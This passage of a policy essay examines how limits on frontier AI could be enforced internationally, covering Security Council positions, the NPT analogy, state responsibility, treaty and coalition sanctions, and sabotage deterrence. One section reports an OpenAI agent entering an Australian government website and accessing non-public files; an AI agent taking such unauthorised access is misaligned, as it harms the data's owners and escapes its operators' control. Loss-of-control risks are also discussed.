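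Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI in nearly the same words at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. But American policy changes with the president. Under President Biden, the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's 2024 meeting on the subject. A later president might support common standards again, but could still use the veto to protect American companies from anything stronger.

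China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation across borders and supported better regulation and emergency response. He also said that large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. A year earlier, a Chinese vice foreign minister had told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on AI governance, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

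Fu also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and forming cliques in the technology sector. He meant mainly the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China and has asked its allies to do the same. He returned to this criticism in the Council on 24 November, the day Guterres asked for common baselines. He said that all countries had a right to use technology peacefully and that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

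Iran made a similar argument about enrichment under Article IV of the NPT. Sanctions on an AI program would consist largely of the technological barriers that Fu opposes, so China's support for global governance does not imply support for enforcement. However, China voted for such barriers against Iran and North Korea when it agreed that their programs were dangerous. American opposition has also allowed China to call for cooperation on AI without having to say what limits it would accept for its own companies.

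Russia, like the United States, wanted governments to set their own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that people should remain in control of AI, but that each state should decide how, and that international talks should be among governments and proceed by consensus. Russia's mission also objected to the Council as a forum. It warned that the Western members would use their numbers to impose a self-serving approach that strengthened their lead in AI, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia could veto any such attempt, so the warning is perhaps better read as a statement that it would.

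A resolution would also need votes from elected members such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Non-aligned governments would find it harder to defend an AI rule that the leading powers had written for them than to defend the NPT, a treaty they had joined.

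### Why the nuclear bargain is harder to repeat

The NPT initially required little of the nuclear powers. It recognised the weapons they already had and made it harder for other states to catch up. Even China and France, which joined late, kept their privileges as nuclear powers. An AI treaty on the same pattern would have to preserve a ranking that companies are still trying to change.

| Permanent member | First nuclear test | Position in frontier AI | Effect of freezing the present ranking |
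|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Leads | Keeps its lead but cannot extend it |
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | Far behind | Stays far behind |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Home to an American-owned leader | Depends on foreign companies |
| France | 1960 | One well-known developer, behind the leaders | Stays behind |
| China | 1964 | Second | Stays second |

China would have little reason to accept a freeze that made it permanently second. An equal limit would suit China better, but the United States would lose its lead, and Trump has promised not to "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. If the limit were as low as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, both countries would also have to stop developing models of the kind their companies already sell. The NPT did not require the nuclear powers to give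 up anything comparable immediately.

The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the nuclear powers were also competing. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the United States had roughly 29,000 nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union had about 9,000 and went on to build many more. The two superpowers agreed to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons while continuing their own arms race. The United States and China could in theory do the same with AI.

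However, both countries want to supply AI to everyone else. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share the technology's benefits, and Fu promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Nuclear exporters also competed to sell reactors, but they could do so without selling bombs, whereas an AI company's most dangerous model may also be its best product.

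Even if the United States and China made a deal and wanted to enforce it with sanctions, Britain, France or Russia could veto them. The NPT eventually gave all five permanent members a privilege to protect, but in AI these three would be closer to the position of the non-nuclear states. Britain and France may favour common standards partly because these would give them some influence over American and Chinese laboratories. Russia would gain much less from enforcing a bargain that left it behind.

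### Whether shared fear could be enough

Rivals have cooperated out of fear before. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and banned most nuclear tests. Fear of terrorists helped all five permanent members agree on resolution 1540. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

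Bengio told the Council that AI was a threat no member would choose and none could contain alone. If the American and Chinese governments come to believe this, they may reach an agreement despite competing, because neither would gain from winning a race to build something it could not control.

The best evidence so far is the dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington, their officials had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A further exchange was due by November. In its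 statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", so his government's willingness to set up the channel suggests more concern than his speeches do. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation through the channel might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. Over time, the two governments might also build a shared record of what goes wrong.

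But de Mooij rightly calls the deal "narrow", since telling a rival about an accident does not limit what either side may build. The announcement came a day after Xi and Trump met and two days after the United States had rejected global controls in the Council, so American officials seem to have seen no contradiction between the deal and that rejection. Fu complained about technological barriers and "bloc confrontation" in a speech on 24 November, which suggests that the dialogue had not settled the quarrel over chips.

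Terrorist use seems a more promising subject than loss of control. The two governments would give up little by agreeing to keep AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans such weapons. The United States showed some interest in September 2025, when Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify compliance with the convention. Such an agreement could lead to shared tests of dangerous capabilities, which would have other uses.

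Agreement on loss of control would be much harder, because each government would have to restrict its own companies and trust the other to do the same. A government that fears only its own laboratories can slow them down without a treaty, but one that fears its rival's laboratories more will want inspections first, and neither government has offered to admit the other's inspectors. A serious accident might make agreement easier, but it could also make one side speed up if its leaders decided that developing more advanced AI first was the safest course.

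### When a state answers for a company

Governments ran the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea, so the Council knew whom to address. Private companies build most frontier AI. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

Under general international law, a state does not answer for everything its companies do. The usual reference is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A company's act counts as the state's own in a few situations:

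- The company was exercising governmental authority that the law had given it.
- It acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state afterwards acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own.

The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" over those operations. By that standard, neither American subsidies for data centres nor the Chinese government's broad influence over business would make the state responsible for everything an AI company does. The state could, however, be responsible if its military ordered a company to train a model.

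A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, but not that Albania had laid them. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged farms and forests in the United States.

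AI companies that cause harm abroad are a little like that smelter, but its fumes came from a known place for years, and Canada had agreed to arbitration. A government may learn of an AI company's mistake only after the harm is over, and lawyers disagree about how much care the government must take beforehand. After repeated incidents, it would be harder for the government to excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

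A treaty could settle the question. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires states to authorise and supervise the companies. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which had not. A similar article for AI would fit well with the licensing that Bengio asked for, and would let a foreign government complain to a company's home state instead of suing the company.

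The Council doesn't need to settle any of this before it acts. In resolution 1267 (1999) it sanctioned the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, for sheltering Osama bin Laden, without finding that they had ordered his attacks. It could likewise sanction a government that refused to stop a dangerous company, or the company itself, as it did with several firms in resolution 1737.

Listing a company works only if the states that hold its assets cooperate. An American laboratory has most of its money, staff and computers in the United States. Other countries could freeze its local accounts, bar it from their markets and refuse visas to its managers, but the American government would have to freeze its main accounts and shut down its data centres. That government would first have to vote for the sanctions, or at least abstain. The same is true of a Chinese company and the Chinese government.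 A 2021 Chinese law also lets Chinese firms sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them.

A home state willing to do all this would hardly need the Council, because it could order the company to stop under its own law. UN sanctions might still help a home state that had already decided to act, if the company tried to move its work abroad or the government wanted international backing for an unpopular order.

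### An intrusion in Australia

While the Council was meeting on 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed files, some of them not public. De Mooij says the target was a database of health statistics. On the same day that Albanese reported this unauthorised access by a foreign company, the company's chief executive addressed the Council.

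Australia had little prospect of getting the Security Council to act. Any UN member may bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council, but one intrusion into a statistics database is hardly a threat to the peace, and the United States could have vetoed any sanctions. A legal claim against the United States would also have been weak. The intrusion would not count as an American breach merely because OpenAI is an American company, unless American officials had ordered the access or had known about it and failed to act.

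Acting against the company directly would have been legally easier, since Australia has sanctioned hackers without the UN before. In January 2024 it imposed financial sanctions and a travel ban on Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian it held responsible for stealing the records of millions of customers of the health insurer Medibank. Australian sanctions law can apply to companies as well as people.

OpenAI would be much harder for Australia to sanction than Ermakov. Many people and firms in Australia use OpenAI's products and would lose them if paying the company became a crime, whereas hardly any Australians had lawful business with Ermakov. He was accused of deliberate theft, while an AI agent can enter a website without anyone at the company intending it. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence and would have to weigh any penalty against that relationship.

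Publicity was therefore a sensible response, and it probably embarrassed OpenAI more than a small fine would have. Albanese could also seek assurances from the company, or make access to Australian customers conditional on safer testing. But only American authorities could halt OpenAI's work in the United States, and their representative was telling the Council that other countries should regulate AI for their own people.

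## Ways of enforcing AI limits when one or both conditions are missing

Australia was dealing with one company and one intrusion. Governments would have a harder problem if they agreed on a limit for AI training and a state then let someone exceed it. Suppose all five permanent members and most other governments have publicly accepted MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but two states allow runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One is the small state imagined earlier, with no veto and no patron, where a developer with 20,000 H100-type chips needs about 35 days to finish one. The other is a permanent member, where a company with 200,000 such chips needs three and a half days.

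The permanent member could veto any sanctions against itself. If the limit is only a political statement, neither state has broken a binding rule. Governments could try to enforce the limit in five ways.

| Route | What replaces a treaty baseline | What happens to the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Council sanctions on weaker states and armed groups | The Council's own powers under the Charter | It still protects the permanent members |
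| A treaty with its own enforcement | Nothing; governments create the baseline | Another body takes the decision |
| Sanctions by a coalition | National laws | The coalition avoids the Council |
| Procedures fixed in advance, or a General Assembly vote | An earlier decision, or a recommendation | It cannot stop the response |
| Threatened sabotage | Fear of attack | Rivals act without the Council |

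### Council sanctions on weaker states and armed groups

The permanent members of the Security Council could exempt their own AI programs and use the Council to enforce limits on everyone else. Against a small state, they could adapt resolution 1737, the first to impose sanctions on Iran. An armed or criminal group could hardly afford a large training run, so measures against it would concern models it had stolen or downloaded. The Council could freeze the group's money and require governments to close its accounts with computing providers. It could also require every state to punish people who help such groups, as resolution 1540 did for weapons of mass destruction.

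The Security Council's permanent members can agree to sanction criminal groups even when they are hostile to one another. In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council unanimously adopted sanctions aimed at Haiti's gangs and froze the assets of one leader, Jimmy Chérizier. But guns kept arriving, many of them from the United States, and by mid-2025 UN officials estimated that gangs controlled about 90 per cent of the capital. Hackers using a copied AI model would probably be harder to identify than Chérizier, who gave press conferences.

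The main problem with this approach is that it leaves out the developers most likely to build something dangerous. The small state could also complain that the Council was punishing it for work that American companies do routinely. The NPT was unequal too, but its members had accepted the inequality. Here the permanent members would need at least four elected members to vote for an inequality that nobody had agreed to.

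Keeping terrorists from making a pathogen with AI seems worthwhile even if it does nothing about OpenAI, because armed groups have violent aims whichever model they use. The same argument is less convincing for states, because a training run is no safer when a company runs it in California or Hangzhou.

In the example, the Council could order sanctions on the small state within days, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test. Customs officers would then have about a month to make a difference. The small state might also gain a patron by inviting an American or Chinese company to own the data centre, which would give that company's government a reason to veto sanctions. The permanent member would carry on, since it could veto any sanctions against itself.

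### A treaty with its own enforcement

Members of a treaty can give themselves the power to penalise one another without going to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* gives this power to the Conference of the States Parties, a meeting of all the members. The Conference has three main options:

- It can suspend a member's rights under the convention if the member misses a deadline for correcting a problem.
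- It can recommend collective measures to all members if prohibited activities may seriously damage the convention's purpose.
- In cases of "particular gravity", it must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

No member has a veto. Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) explains that the Conference first tries for consensus but can then decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The collective measures cannot include force. Trapp spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. He thinks its procedures worked well until chemical attacks in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury divided the members.

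Those attacks led to accusations against a small state and a permanent member under the same treaty, so they are a real version of the two-state example. Syria missed a deadline set by the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller elected body. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures for the first time (OPCW 2023). It asked members to keep certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria. Newsday reported the vote as 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions.

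Russia, which had vetoed Security Council sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons in 2017, could not veto this decision. But the Conference could only make a recommendation, and Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights.

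Russia itself has faced a milder response. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accuses it of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces in breach of the convention. FDD (2026), an American think tank that wants tougher measures, complained in February that members had only made statements, requested clarification and kept Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council. Members have also voted to keep Russia off the council. It missed a seat by one vote in 2023, and in November 2026 it received 46 votes to Poland's 117, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

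Russia's power only partly explains the difference, because OPCW investigators had blamed Syrian forces for particular attacks, some with the nerve agent sarin, while Britain was still asking for a similar investigation in Ukraine. But the votes against Russia show that a permanent member can lose in a body where it has no veto, and that losing may do it very little harm.

#### MIRI's complaint and sanctions articles

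Scher and colleagues borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention for their AI agreement, but they change who decides. Their Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and each could block any action. (Their commentary says that Article XII lets the convention's own Executive Council recommend sanctions, but the text gives that power to the Conference.) A complaint would proceed as follows:

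1. A party raises its concern with another party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

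Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A state could take them against members and non-members, without waiting for the Executive Council to recommend them. It would have to use them only as a last resort, target only what was needed to prevent superintelligence, and publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

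Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an "armed attack", and a training run is not one. A state that joined the agreement would arguably have consented in advance to action on its own territory, but a state that stayed out would not have. Under Article 103, the parties could not use a new treaty to escape the Charter's ban on force. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike.

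The If Anyone Builds It draft has a fairer voting rule. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides by majority with no veto. But the United States and China would be less likely to join a body that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues say their own arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". The If Anyone Builds It draft also seems to draw on the lesson of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

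#### The Secure Chips Agreement

A treaty's members could also penalise a state by refusing to sell to it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met an international agency's safeguards. He models this on Article III of the NPT, which places a similar condition on nuclear exports. Suppliers would start by giving each chip a unique number and recording its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies.

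The supply chain for advanced AI chips is well suited to enforcing limits. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making these chips. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

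Belfield expects some states to smuggle chips or learn to make their own, and others to resent a system that divides them into haves and have-nots. He also thinks the agreement could increase tension with China. Suppliers have since become a problem too, as the United States has moved to loosen export controls that Belfield thought would last because both main parties supported them. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than the rules then allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. If a government can get restricted chips by paying for them, it has less reason to accept inspections.

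#### The two states under a treaty

If the small state had joined the MIRI agreement, it could face inspectors within about a week of a complaint. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, it would lose access to new chips, but the 20,000 it already had would keep working.

If the permanent member were Britain, France or Russia, it would start with no veto under Scher and colleagues' agreement, so it would be as exposed as the small state. The United States or China could block both the inspection and the finding, and its company might also finish training before the five days allowed for an explanation ended. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts.

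That could work at declared sites, but only if each country had already let the other's inspectors in. The whole approach depends on consent from the states that most need restraining.

### Sanctions by a coalition

Governments can also act together without a new treaty or a Council vote. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some equipment the following year. The American rules also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology.

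The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the limits set by the first version of the rules. The United States extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023.

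Smuggling has weakened the controls as well. Belfield considered it fairly insignificant in 2024. A year later, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, seven times the small state's stock in the example. The range is too wide for the median to be reliable, but even a fairly low estimate would mean enough chips for a serious training run.

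China has also been able to retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year.

#### Russia since 2022

The sanctions on Russia are a larger test because their target is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed sanctions anyway. They immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and banned exports of many goods with military uses.

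Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 and then grew by about 4 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024, helped by military spending. The Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only 10 per cent below their level before the full-scale invasion. But researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices for such controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for others.

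This resembles the record of UN sanctions, which have constrained their targets more often than they have persuaded them to change course. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in November 2026 despite sanctions. Its economy might have done better without them, but nobody can observe that directly, so growth figures alone cannot show that the sanctions failed.

#### Whether coalition measures are legal

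A state may generally refuse to trade with another unless it has promised otherwise. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are bound by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which prohibits most export bans. China complained to the WTO about the US chip controls in December 2022. The United States relies on the agreement's Article XXI, which lets members protect their "essential security interests", and says that no WTO panel can question its judgement. However, in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed. A final ruling on the chip controls is unlikely because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new judges.

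Article XXI also supports nuclear sanctions better than AI sanctions. It expressly allows controls on nuclear materials and exempts measures that members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace. It does not mention AI chips, so a coalition would have to argue that the chips were military supplies or that there was an emergency in international relations.

Freezing another state's reserves is harder to justify because it would normally violate that state's rights. The usual defence is that a state may take countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful steps to make another state stop its own breach. Russia's invasion of Ukraine plainly violated the Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether countries other than Ukraine may take countermeasures in response. That is a better legal question than Russia's claim that only the Council may impose sanctions.

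In the AI example, this defence would fail if governments had agreed on the compute limit only in a political statement, because neither state would have broken a legal obligation. A treaty baseline may therefore matter more outside the Security Council than inside it, since the Council needs only a threat to the peace to impose sanctions. The European Union could cite a treaty breach when it sanctioned Russians over riot control agents. Its chemical weapons sanctions apply to 25 people and 6 entities in all, according to Ukrinform's *EU sanctions Russia over use of chemical weapons in war against Ukraine*.

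#### The two states under coalition sanctions

Within days, the chip-making countries could refuse the small state new chips and replacement parts, close its accounts with foreign computing providers, and bar the developer's products from their markets. The training run might still finish, but the developer would struggle to make money from the result or to train a successor.

A coalition would have much less power over either leading country. China already faces many of the chip controls, so threatening them again would add little. The United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, which in theory gives those suppliers great power over American AI companies, but the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. Coalition sanctions work best when the target needs the coalition more than the coalition needs the target, and hardly any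 coalition has that advantage over the United States.

### Procedures fixed in advance, and the General Assembly

A veto cannot block a response that needs no new decision. Sanctions on Iran were restored this way through snapback, and the Security Council could design something similar for AI. Sanctions might begin automatically a few days after inspectors reported a training run above the limit, unless the Council voted to stop them.

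Other organisations have comparable rules. Trapp explains that when one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests a short-notice inspection of another, only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block it. The WTO authorises a state that wins a dispute to retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agrees that it should not. Until December 2025, European Union governments had to renew the freeze on Russia's reserves unanimously every six months. They then made the freeze open-ended by majority vote, so that Hungary alone could not release the money by vetoing a renewal.

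These rules remove one way to block action, but opponents look for others. The United States disabled the WTO's appeal body by blocking the appointment of judges, much as China and Russia later stopped the Iran sanctions committee and its experts from functioning. Governments may also be reluctant to use an automatic power. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested one of these inspections.

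Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest enforcing the limit partly through chips designed to stop after a set number of operations, or to keep working only with a valid licence. A veto in the UN Security Council would not affect these controls. They admit that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use. Someone would also have to control the licences, and it is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese officials switch off American data centres, or China accepting the reverse.

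#### What the General Assembly can recommend

If the Council is deadlocked, states that want action can turn to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine members of the Council can call such a session, and because that vote is procedural, no permanent member can veto it. But the Assembly cannot order sanctions, and Article 25 does not oblige members to follow its recommendations.

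The UN General Assembly has recommended an embargo against a great power before. In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, it asked all states to stop sending China and North Korea arms, petroleum and atomic energy materials, among other goods. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this measure in the Security Council. Several American allies tightened their controls, but Britain relaxed its own in 1957. The embargo was at most one of several reasons for the armistice that ended the fighting in July 1953. The precedent is also imperfect because the government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the UN.

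The Assembly has been more cautious about Russia. In March 2022, 141 members voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine, but the Assembly did not recommend sanctions. Most of those 141 never imposed any. The following month, the Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto. This makes a permanent member defend its veto in public, though the veto still stands.

#### The two states under these procedures

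Automatic sanctions could apply to the small state without a new debate in the Council. They would be most useful as a deterrent, since a government that knew they would follow might not start the run. Miller found that American sanctions also worked mainly in this way.

The permanent member would have had to vote for the procedure, or at least abstain, before anyone could use it. Russia and China accepted snapback when its target was Iran, but it is doubtful that any permanent member would accept an equivalent that could apply to itself. One might accept if it trusted its own companies to obey the limit and feared that a rival's would not. But if inspectors later reported one of its companies, it could call the process invalid, as Russia and China did in 2025. The General Assembly could then recommend an embargo, which might help a coalition recruit members but would not bind them.

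### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on threats instead of sanctions. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that every state would hold back if it expected this. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

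The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, to physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to kill civilians or start a wider war. Sabotage doesn't require a treaty or a Security Council vote, and a government could use it against a permanent member.

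Sabotage has usually only delayed nuclear programs. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on enrichment. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 did serious damage but also led Iran to shut out inspectors. These cases are better evidence about sabotage than about deterrence, because no attack occurs when a threat succeeds.

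Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI is gradual and hard for outsiders to see. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI agreement, worries that by the time a rival was sure a project had crossed the line, it might be too late to stop it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line, since states have often restrained themselves when they were unsure what would provoke a response.

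The reply has some merit, because uncertainty can make leaders cautious. But under this version a government would have to attack first, possibly on ambiguous intelligence, and convince its rival that it would do so, whereas under nuclear deterrence it mostly has to wait until someone attacks it. This version also has little support in law. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Osirak even though Israel claimed self-defence.

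A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would partly address the criticism that the lines are unclear, since both sides would know what counted as a violation. Rivals would still need to detect violations. They might notice the small state's only large data centre within 35 days and disable its power supply. The small state could do little in return, so the threat might well deter it, but its weakness would also tempt stronger states to attack on thin evidence.

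In the permanent member, the forbidden run would occupy one of several large data centres for less than four days, and from outside it might look like ordinary work. A rival would probably have to attack before it was sure the run was forbidden, and all five permanent members have nuclear weapons. Even if the strike destroyed the data centre, the company might already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Covertly corrupting the run would be less dangerous than bombing the building, but if the company took the failure for a technical fault, it would probably start again.
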